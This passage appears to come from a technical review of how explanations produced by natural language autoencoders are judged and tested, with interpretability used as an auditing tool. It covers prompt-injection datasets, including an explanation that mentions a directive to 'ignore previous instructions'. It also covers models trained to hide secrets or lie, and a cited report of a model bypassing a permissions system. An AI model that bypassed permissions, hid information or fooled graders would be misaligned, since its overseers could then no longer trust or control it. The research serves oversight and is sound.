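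A judge can answer many questions from the topic alone, so Lek and colleagues also tested whether explanations identify the particular text. They made 658 pairs of similar texts and wrote a question for each pair that the two texts answer differently. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", for example, give different answers to "Who lent the book?" For each text, the explanation of the other text in the pair is the *hard negative*. The measure compares how likely the judge is to give the right answer with each explanation:

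separation = log [ *P*(right answer | matching explanation) / *P*(right answer | hard negative) ]

Suppose the right answer is Alice. If the judge gives it a probability of 0.8 with the matching explanation and 0.2 with the hard negative, the separation is log 4, or about 1.39 nats (units of the natural logarithm). If both explanations say only that someone lent a book, both probabilities are 0.5 and the separation is 0. The researchers asked each question with the two answers in both orders to cancel out any preference for the first option.

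In NLAs trained for the study, the separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats at the start of reconstruction training to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred steps. The explanations were therefore becoming more specific to their texts in a way a reader could use.

The separation has two parts, each measured against the judge's answer with no explanation. Late in training, the matching explanation raised the log-probability of the right answer by 0.31 to 0.49 nats, and the hard negative lowered it by 0.91 to 1.86 nats. The judge was at chance with no explanation, so these figures correspond to raising the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to about 0.68 to 0.82, or lowering it to about 0.08 to 0.20.

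With two options, the gain cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the penalty has no upper limit. The judge is also supposed to give the wrong answer after reading a good explanation of the other text. The larger penalty therefore doesn't mean that the explanations mislead more than they inform.

### Mostly unsupported claims, mostly right answers

Lek and colleagues applied the same judges to four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models.

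| Model the NLA describes | Classification questions answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the text taken up by such claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

These results are compatible because the two judges test different things. The classification questions are mostly about broad properties, and a false detail can still reveal one. A reader can correctly infer from an invented surname that one text is about a person, and from the wrong Korean chronicle that another is about Korean history. A researcher who wants to know a text's topic can therefore learn a lot from a description whose claims are mostly false, but one who wants to know which person the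 model was representing could easily be misled.

Reporting only one score would hide this. The NLA for Qwen looks nearly as good as the other three when judged only on the utility questions, although it made by far the most unsupported claims. All four look close to useless when source support is the only measure.

Lek and colleagues list their reliance on automated judgments as a limitation and report no test of the three judges against human labels. The source-support judge may well be too strict. For instance, it may reject reasonable inferences about a text's genre, though its instructions allow them. But strictness is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the true share of bad claims about Gemma-3-27B were 50% instead of 76.3%, the judge would have to be rejecting more than half of the claims that the source supports, even if it caught every bad one.

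### Did training make the claims worse?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat over training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs with the same method on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B, and report that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. The correlation between the two was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

The correlations overstate the conflict. They use an index that averages the share of bad claims and the number of writing defects, each divided by its starting value. The share of bad claims rose by at most 11 percentage points from a high base. Writing defects roughly doubled or more, rising by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation to between about 1.4 and 1.6. Most of the rise in the index must therefore come from worse writing, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also observed. Any two quantities that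 grow during training will also correlate strongly.

The remaining disagreement could come from the models, the judges or the definitions. Haiku judged whether claims were false, while DeepSeek also counted claims that the source neither supported nor contradicted. An NLA that adds more unsupported guesses over time would score worse under DeepSeek's definition than under Haiku's.

The rise plausibly occurs because training rewards any text that helps rebuild the activation, whether or not the text is true or readable. Lek and colleagues tried to improve the reward without using the source text to compute it. The usual reward compares the original activation with a single rebuilt one, so an informative explanation can go unrewarded. For example, suppose an explanation narrows the possibilities to two activations that point in opposite directions. Their average is zero, so the best single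 guess is no closer than a guess made without the explanation.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and rewards explanations that help a model remove the noise. A noisy activation still lies closer to one of the two directions, so knowing that only those two are possible now helps the model remove the noise. Flow-NLA lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma, and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus. Accuracy on the classification questions changed by no more than a percentage point.

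The drop is useful, but most claims were still unsupported. The researchers also warn that they can't attribute the improvement to the reward alone because the setups differed in other ways. The separate scores show that the explanations contained fewer false details and were about as informative as before.

### One yes-or-no question for each dataset

Splitting every explanation into claims takes a lot of compute. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead had a judge decide only whether each of 4,705,657 explanations was about the threat in question. They wanted to know which tokens an auditor should have a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe, so they had the NLA describe every token in four datasets.

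The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received only the explanation and the question and had to answer with one word. A program counted answers beginning with "y" as yes and everything else as no.

| Dataset | What the question asks about | Share answered yes, across models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | An instruction hidden in the text the model is processing | 13% to 25% |
| Tensor Trust | The model obeying an instruction from its input instead of doing its original task | 68% to 86% |
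| Liars' Bench | The model lying or concealing something | 1% to 2% |
| Taboo models | A secret word that the model has learned to hint at but never say, or something related to it | 16% to 30% |

For OpenPromptInjection, the researchers knew exactly where the attacker's text was. Within the user's message, the judge returned "yes" for 22% to 34% of the explanations of tokens inside that text, depending on the model, and for 0.4% to 1.7% of the explanations of tokens outside it. One message contained a film review followed by an attack. The explanation for the word "and" in the review was about a quiz or a writing prompt. Thirty tokens later, in the attacker's text, the explanation mentioned a directive to ignore previous instructions.

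For the taboo models, a program can check the judge directly by searching each explanation for the secret word. The judge answered yes for 98% of the explanations that contained the word, and 88% to 93% of its yes answers were for explanations that contained it. The other yes answers may still be correct, because a related concept also counts.

The NLAs probably did not copy the secret words from the text, since a secret word appeared in only 3 of the 384 transcripts. When three models with different secrets received identical prompts, explanations named the right model's word at 12% to 25% of tokens and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The judge's answers here track something in the activations.

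The same method failed on Tensor Trust, where the judge answered yes less often when an attack had succeeded than when it had not. The prompts in this dataset instruct the model to protect an access code, so explanations also mention following an instruction when the model is protecting the code. The judge had to determine where the instruction came from, but it was given only the explanation, which was usually not enough to tell. The problem was milder on OpenPromptInjection, where the system message that states the model's real task got more yes answers than the average token.

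Limiting the judge to a fixed set of answers does not help when it lacks the information to choose between them. One solution would be to give the judge the transcript. Another would be to ask about something specific to the attack, such as whether the explanation mentions revealing the access code. Testing the question first on transcripts with no attack would have exposed the fault with little effort.

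The study's main practical finding is that auditors don't need a description of every token. A simple classifier picked 5% of the tokens using only their place in the conversation. On three of the four datasets, describing just those tokens gave at least one relevant explanation in at least 95.8% as many transcripts as describing every token did. On the fourth, Liars' Bench, the ratio was 81.3%. The Tensor Trust result means little, because choosing tokens at random also reached 100%.

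This measure counts any yes as a success, even a mistaken one. If each irrelevant explanation had an independent 1% chance of getting a yes, an auditor who read all of the roughly 140 explanations for an average OpenPromptInjection transcript would have about a 75% chance of finding at least one false yes. Reading only seven would reduce this to about 7%. Choosing a few tokens could therefore reduce false alarms, although Torrielli and colleagues did not test this. Their labels show whether an explanation is relevant to the audit, not whether it is true. They note that all of the labels come from one judge model and that human review is still needed.

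### Audit questions with known answers

A better test for an audit is whether the explanation reveals something that researchers can establish independently. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes several such tests built around Qwen3-8B, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

One group of tests concerns the author of a text: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essayist's native language. The researchers removed texts that gave away the answer. Opus read several explanations from one text and listed each distinct claim about the author, along with the answers compatible with it. The researchers instructed Opus not to reconcile conflicting claims, because a program would combine them and give partial credit. This is close to a rubric-constrained judge, since Opus interprets each claim and a rule computes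 the score.

Qwen usually answered these questions better from the explanations than from the text itself, and this held for almost all of the 32 wordings the researchers tried. The explanations therefore seem to reveal information that the model encodes but does not readily output.

Another test checks whether an explanation reveals why the model made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. To see whether the wrong mark had caused an error, the researchers removed it and asked again. Opus then read an explanation of the activation at the last mark and estimated the probability that Qwen had been influenced by it. The gold label comes from Qwen's behavior, so an explanation can't earn credit just by describing the text. Scores on this test stopped improving early in training, and none of the changes to the NLA helped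 much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark.

Their taboo test is stricter than the fixed question that Torrielli and colleagues used. Opus did not know the secret word. It guessed three words from the explanation, and a program compared those guesses with the secret word. A vague explanation about the night sky might get a yes when the question already contains "moon", but it might not lead a judge to guess "moon".

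Other tests relied more on the judge's discretion. When Qwen invented facts because a tool was broken, Opus rated from 0 to 10 whether the explanation showed that the facts were invented, counting 7 or more as a pass. Any threshold would be arbitrary, but the researchers found that about 1% of explanations from honest transcripts passed this one. They did not use this test to compare NLAs because the results varied too much between training runs. On mathematics problems, Opus judged whether the explanation mentioned a plausible method for reaching the model's answer, which need not be the method the model used. One success in five explanations was enough.

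Scores on all these tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, recovery of the taboo words kept improving, but scores for mathematical methods and historical periods declined even though reconstruction was still improving. A developer who tracked only one of the tests could easily stop training too early or too late.

### When the judge becomes a reward

Bazzani and Mossing also used a judge to train the NLA. After 500 steps of ordinary training, they added a reward for accurate claims for another 50. Opus read the source text, four continuations that Qwen had generated, and eight explanations in shuffled order, then gave each explanation a score *s* from 1 to 9. The extra reward was

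*β*(*s* − 5)/4

which runs from −*β* to +*β*. They chose *β* so that this term accounted for about half of the variation in the total reward.

The share of accurate claims rose substantially. Sensitivity fell for concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but the other tests showed no meaningful loss. Opus also judged claim accuracy, so part of the gain could come from learning what Opus accepts. Regrading the claims with a different judge or human reviewers would show how much.

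In an earlier experiment, penalizing false claims throughout training made them rarer, but apparently by making the explanations vague and hedged. One source text announced a Korean-language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA wrongly attributed the event to a student organization at UC Berkeley and a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting", which is correct but much less informative than a correct name would have been. Using support questions alone rewards the same kind of caution.

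The prompt that Bazzani and Mossing published for the 50-step phase is meant to prevent this. It instructs Opus to give almost no credit for vague statements, to score a short explanation with no errors above a detailed one with some, and not to penalize claims that nobody can check. Opus had to balance these instructions in a single score. If the longer experiment used similar instructions, an NLA could have raised its score by replacing risky details with safe generalities. The 50-step phase made explanations only slightly vaguer, raising Opus's vagueness rating from 3.2 to 3.6.

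Rewarding an explanation for how well a reader can answer questions from it seems to cause the opposite problem. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to reconstruct a source text of up to 64 tokens from one activation. A separate language model then read only the reconstruction and answered one question about the gist of the source and one about a detail. The training reward included the scores for those answers and a score for recovering names and numbers.

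Four rounds of this training with activations from Llama 3.1 8B raised the gist score from 0.415 to 0.593 and the detail score from 0.500 to 0.624. The average length grew from 27 to 49 words. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28.4%. With a larger Mistral model, this share rose from 0.3% to 55.5%.

This is the padding problem of coverage questions. The score for names and numbers penalizes invented ones but not repeated ones, because it compares sets. Qwen3-32B answered the questions and judged the answers for both the training reward and the main evaluation, so these gains also need an independent check.

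A combined reward that adds points for correct answers and subtracts points for false claims and repetition could limit both problems. The hard-negative measure would be a useful check on this reward. If an explanation became as vague as "an academic event", a judge could not use it to distinguish two similar announcements from different universities, so its separation would fall toward zero even as its claim accuracy rose.

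### Grading the same explanations both ways

A direct test of rubric-constrained judging would have the same judge grade the same explanations twice, once with an overall verdict and once with fixed questions, then compare both results with human labels. Asgari et al. did this for security reports. Lek et al. and Torrielli et al. used only narrow questions, so their results can't show whether an overall verdict would have done worse.

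Bazzani and Mossing used Opus to give explanations an overall score from 1 to 9 during training and to grade explanations claim by claim during evaluation. They had most of what is needed to compare the two methods on the same explanations, but they do not report how well the methods agree. Training on the overall score raised the share of accurate claims, which suggests some relationship between the two. However, that is a trend across many explanations, and it could hold even if the methods often disagreed about which of two explanations was better.

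The comparison would need little extra setup because training already produces groups of eight explanations for the same activation. A researcher could rank each group twice, once by overall score and once by the answers to fixed questions. People could then check the claims in the explanations where the rankings differ most, plus a random sample of the rest. Human labels are the expensive part, but without them, agreement between the two rankings would show only that Opus is consistent with itself.

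The sample should include vague explanations and explanations that contradict themselves, like the one that gave a singer three real names, because the two methods are likely to differ most on these.

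## What the score does not show about the model

Human labels would show whether a judge grades explanations correctly, but not whether the explanations describe the model accurately, because human graders and the judge would check the claims against the same evidence. If that evidence is the source text, a claim can pass without describing the activation, or fail even though it describes something the model represents.

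### Text, activation and behavior

Suppose an NLA description of a story says that Mia is carrying a compass. Someone might call this correct because the story gives her a compass, because the activation contains that information, or because the model uses the information to produce its output. A judge given the story can check only the first of these. The first doesn't establish the other two, because an activation at one token position may not contain every detail of the text, and later layers may not use all the details it does contain.

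Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, gives an example of a supported claim that cannot describe the activation. He trained small language models on stories made from a template, then trained NLAs on activations from one point in the middle of each story. One description said that Mia "goes on to juggle". She does, but only after that point, and the story generator picked juggling at random from eight activities. The activation couldn't have contained that choice, so the NLA's guess was lucky. A judge with the whole story would mark the claim as supported.

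*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the opposite case, from Anthropic's work on NLAs. Descriptions of activations from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the user was Russian, so a judge comparing the description with the prompt would call the claim unsupported. But the claim led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated responses, which could well have caused the mistake.

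Showing the judge only the text up to the activation's position would fix the juggling case, but the Russian case would remain a problem whatever text the judge saw. Claims like the one in the Russian case are the main reason to read activations.

### Knowledge that comes from the describing model

A description can also be true because the model that wrote it could produce the answer without the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this with two older methods of describing activations. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a language model with no special training. LIT trains a model to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage.

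The researchers first used a benchmark of simple facts, such as the currency of the United States. As a control, they gave the describing model the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the control each answered 64% of the questions correctly, and Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral 8B, the control did better than both methods. High scores on this benchmark therefore do not show that a method reads anything from the activations beyond the input text.

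The researchers then invented people, gave each a country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and trained the target model on their biographies. The describing model had never seen these biographies. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes matched stereotypes about the person's name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. When the names and attributes were both made up, LIT and Patchscopes got nothing right, although the target model had learned the facts.

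The reverse test is more worrying for anyone grading descriptions. The researchers taught the made-up facts to the describing model and took activations from a target model that had never seen those facts. LIT correctly answered 12% to 45% of the questions, depending on the attribute. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, because the describing model had learned at most ten values for each attribute. Even so, the descriptions contained facts that the target model did not know.

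Li and colleagues tested models of about 8 billion parameters and did not test NLAs. An NLA's describing model starts as a copy of the target model, so the two share most of their knowledge, and a reader usually can't tell which model a fact came from. The tests with taboo models showed that NLAs extract some information from activations, but a grader still needs to know how much of a particular score comes from the activations.

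As a control, a researcher could have the describing model write descriptions from the source text alone, then have the judge use the same questions to grade these and the descriptions made with the activations. Only the difference between the scores would be evidence that the activations contributed anything.

### One false claim hardly changes the reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) learn by rebuilding activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a good reconstruction is independent evidence that a description is accurate, using a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Denamganaï took one activation from near the end of each of 40 conversations and compared its description with up to eight rival descriptions. The NLA's second model, the *reconstructor*, turned every description back into an activation. Each description's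 score was the cosine between its rebuilt activation and the real one, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.

The measure is the share of rivals that the original description outscores, averaged over conversations. Chance is 50% regardless of the number of rivals.

The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Against versions of itself with one claim changed, it won only 60.2%, with a standard error of 6.7 points over the 35 conversations that had usable altered versions. The 95% interval is 47% to 73%, so the win rate may be no better than chance. Changing two or four claims gave similar results.

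One description made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. An altered version replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and changed nothing else. On average, changing a single claim moved the rebuilt activation only 0.06 degrees further from the real one, while lightly rewording the description without changing its meaning moved it 1.78 degrees further. The score therefore penalized rewording true claims more than making one of them false.

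Denamganaï considers this an upper bound on what a person could learn from the description, since a person never sees the real activation. But the result depends on his assumption that the original description was true. For what appears to be the same NLA, Lek and colleagues' judge marked more than nine in ten claims as unsupported by the source. If "trademark" was wrong to begin with, we should not expect it to outscore "copyright". The near-chance result could therefore mean that the reconstructor ignores true details, that the descriptions contain few true details, or both.

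The rivals also tested only facts about the conversation, so a judge with the transcript could probably have picked out the false ones easily, but he did not check this. Claims about what the model planned or intended remain untested, and a transcript might not help a judge with those.

### Predicting what the model will do

Another test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict the model's behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system in which an AI agent finds a model's odd behavior and edits the prompt to learn what causes it.

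For example, when Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`, it said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The misleading parameter names caused most of these errors. When the agent renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

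The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed this by at most 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In other versions of the test, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

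- an NLA
- a sparse autoencoder with labeled features
- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

None of the tools did better than reading the transcript alone. This held for both target models, with predictors from three developers, and after attempts to improve the prompts and settings.

The tools sometimes helped. In the Gemma example, according to the NLA's description, the model was probably "generating a random integer between min and max", which pointed to the parameter names. In other cases, the tools missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. Their outputs usually mentioned the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, both of which were already in the transcript, but seldom linked them. Among the claims whose edit had changed the behavior, a judge found that the NLA's output explicitly described one as causing the other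 in only 0.6% of cases.

The tools did help in earlier tests on models deliberately trained to have secrets, which a transcript may not reveal. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple mistakes or odd choices, while safety audits often investigate more complex behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive.

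The result means that a description can pass every rubric question about the text and still not help anyone predict the model's behavior. Supporting a causal claim requires evidence from changing the supposed cause.

### Falsifying one claim at a time

Dingeto proposes a test of whether a reconstruction depends on a particular claim. Let *h* be the real activation, *ĥ* the one rebuilt from a description *z*, and *f* the average cosine between rebuilt activations and unrelated real ones. The reconstruction score is

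*r*(*z*) = (cos(*ĥ*, *h*) − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The test changes one claim *c* to a false alternative, leaves the rest of the description alone, and measures the drop:

Δ*r*(*c*) = *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z* with *c* falsified)

The claim is *grounded* if the drop exceeds a threshold chosen in advance. In the story about Mia, falsifying "compass" lowered the score by 0.33, and falsifying "juggle" did not lower it. The test therefore identified "juggle" as a lucky guess, which a judge given the story would have passed.

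On a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the average reconstruction score was 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 raised the share to 4.2%. The true share is probably higher, because the method is not very sensitive. In a check where the activation was known to encode a topic, a related procedure recovered that topic only 28% of the time.

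On this NLA, a description with so few grounded claims can still produce a good reconstruction because many details can be wrong without much effect, as long as the general subject is right. Paraphrasing the description kept 89% of the score, while masking its content words left only 4%.

In the artificial stories, Dingeto found another way. One NLA wrote that Mia was at the market with a mirror, but in the story she was in the forest with a compass. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstruction depended on these false words. Changing her name, which was correct, lowered it by only 0.01. The describing model and the reconstructor had learned to use false words as a private code for something in the activation. Such codes appeared in all five runs with the standard training method.

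A reconstructor trained separately from the describing model has not learned the code. When Dingeto used one, the share of coded claims that counted as grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims stayed grounded. The released NLA's score probably does not rely heavily on such codes, since paraphrasing would have destroyed them. Denamganaï likewise found that rewording its descriptions had little effect.

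A claim can be grounded but false, or supported but ungrounded, so a grader needs to check both grounding and support. The grounding test should use an independent reconstructor.

The test still relies on a language model to write the false alternatives, and errors in its edits can distort the results. One model changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of its edits, and another did so in 99.3%. The first model's faulty edits usually rewrote too much, which made claims look about seven times as likely to be grounded. Masking the words of the claim gave nearly the same results as careful edits and doesn't require a language model.

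Even a true, grounded claim may describe information that the model never uses. Dingeto trained some models to keep chosen words easy to read from their activations. On Pythia-160M, a small model, a simple classifier given the activation could then rank true claims about those words above false ones about 96% of the time. Yet replacing the activation hardly changed the model's behavior.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) offers related evidence that a close match to a model's activations is a poor guide to what the model will do. The researchers added a suggestion to a prompt, then looked for edits to the model's activations with the same effect. For one 8-billion-parameter model, edits trained to match the model's outputs recovered 47.8% of the suggestion's effect on those outputs. Edits trained to match the activations reproduced the activations better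 but recovered only 20.4% of the effect on outputs.

### Swapping components that supposedly do the same job

Researchers can test explanations of circuits more directly by changing the components themselves. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging them should leave the model's output almost unchanged. Haklay and colleagues' swap test measures how much the output changes.

An attention head has two sets of weights. The KQ weights determine which positions it attends to, and the OV weights determine what it copies from them. The researchers exchanged each set between two heads separately and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

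dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD<sub>KQ</sub>(*h*₁, *h*₂) + √JSD<sub>OV</sub>(*h*₁, *h*₂))

They calculated this for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts. They graded each grouping with the *silhouette score*. A head's score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to the other heads in its group and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The average over all heads is close to 1 when the groups are tight and well separated, and negative when many heads are closer to another group than to their own.

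The researchers ranked the AI systems' groupings twice, once by this score and once against the published groups. The last column below shows how closely the two rankings agreed, where 1 would mean they were the same and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | AI agent's groups, average | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
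| Name completion, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Colored objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Box contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The published groups score higher than random ones on every circuit, so the distance reflects something about what the heads do. But the best published score is only 0.21, and the agent's averages are close to zero or negative.

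The test can support grouping heads together, but it does not check whether the explanation describes them correctly. If an explanation says that two heads both count letters when both average them, swapping the heads would still change little. The box circuit may be an example, since its published groups score 0.17 even though "value fetcher" describes many of its heads poorly. Two heads that barely affect the output would also look interchangeable whatever they do, so a researcher should first check that removing each head changes the output noticeably.

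### Questions that an experiment can answer

To use such tests in a rubric, a researcher can replace "Does the evidence support this claim?" with a question about the result of one experiment that would come out differently if the claim were false.

Adding four c's to x, a, x, c tests the claim that the attention head in the running-fraction circuit averages the marks, because it halves the average to 1/4 but leaves the count at 2. The question is then "Did the value the head writes fall by about half when four c's were added?" A program can answer it from the recorded values. The answer should be yes if the head averages the marks and no if it counts them.

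The table gives similar questions for other claims. The thresholds for the parameter names are CHIVE's, and the other two are only suggestions.

| Claim | Experiment | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|---|
| The parameter names cause Gemma's error. | Rename the parameters and collect 30 new responses. | The error rate changes by at least 50 percentage points. |
| The model plans to end the line with "rabbit". | Change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuild both activations, and add the difference to the model's activation. | The model ends the line with "mouse" much more often than before. |
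| These two heads have the same function. | Swap their weights. | The output changes less than when either is swapped with heads from other groups. |

Anthropic's researchers ran the experiment in the second row, and Šekrst and Geld report that the model ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

Numerical thresholds can also keep all three possible answers to a support question. In the first row, a change of at least 50 points would mean that the experiment supports the claim, a change of at most 15 would mean that it contradicts the claim, and anything in between would leave the claim open.

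The judge's remaining work is mostly answering narrow questions about texts. It can check whether each of the 30 responses misstates the range, and whether the new prompt differs from the old one only in the parameter names. Karvonen and colleagues similarly used language models to remove experiments that changed several things at once or had unstable results. The judge can also check that the explanation claims no more than the experiment tested. For example, the renaming experiment supports the claim that "the names contribute to the error", but not the stronger claim that "the names are the only cause". The judge should not decide whether the numbers are good enough, because a program can compare them with the threshold.

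Testing every claim with experiments would take time, but it needn't be very expensive when the experiments are prompt edits. A CHIVE investigation with 5 to 15 experiments cost about $1 to $2. Researchers outside the developer often can't run experiments on a model's weights or activations because they don't have access to them. A rubric could require experiments only for the most important claims and mark the others as checked only against the text.

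Claims about what a model believed are harder to rewrite. Karvonen and colleagues cite a claim from Anthropic's safety reports that a model viewed its bypass of a permissions system as legitimate. They note that this is reassuring only if it implies that the model would not have bypassed the system had it thought doing so was illegitimate. A researcher could test this by telling the model plainly that the bypass is forbidden and seeing whether it still goes ahead.

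A positive result would not prove that the model held the belief. Šekrst and Geld make this point about descriptions that suggest a model knows it is being tested. Making a prompt more realistic reduces such descriptions, but it would also reduce them if the activation encoded only how artificial the prompt looked. The rubric should therefore record only that a particular change to the prompt or activation had a particular effect.

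To test a judge on claims about internal states, researchers need cases where they know the state because they caused it. Denamganaï suggests adding a vector for some disposition to a model's activations while keeping the transcript the same. A judge that read only the transcript could then do no better than chance at telling the altered state from the original. Researchers would still have to confirm that the vector had produced the intended state, for example by examining how the model continued the conversation.
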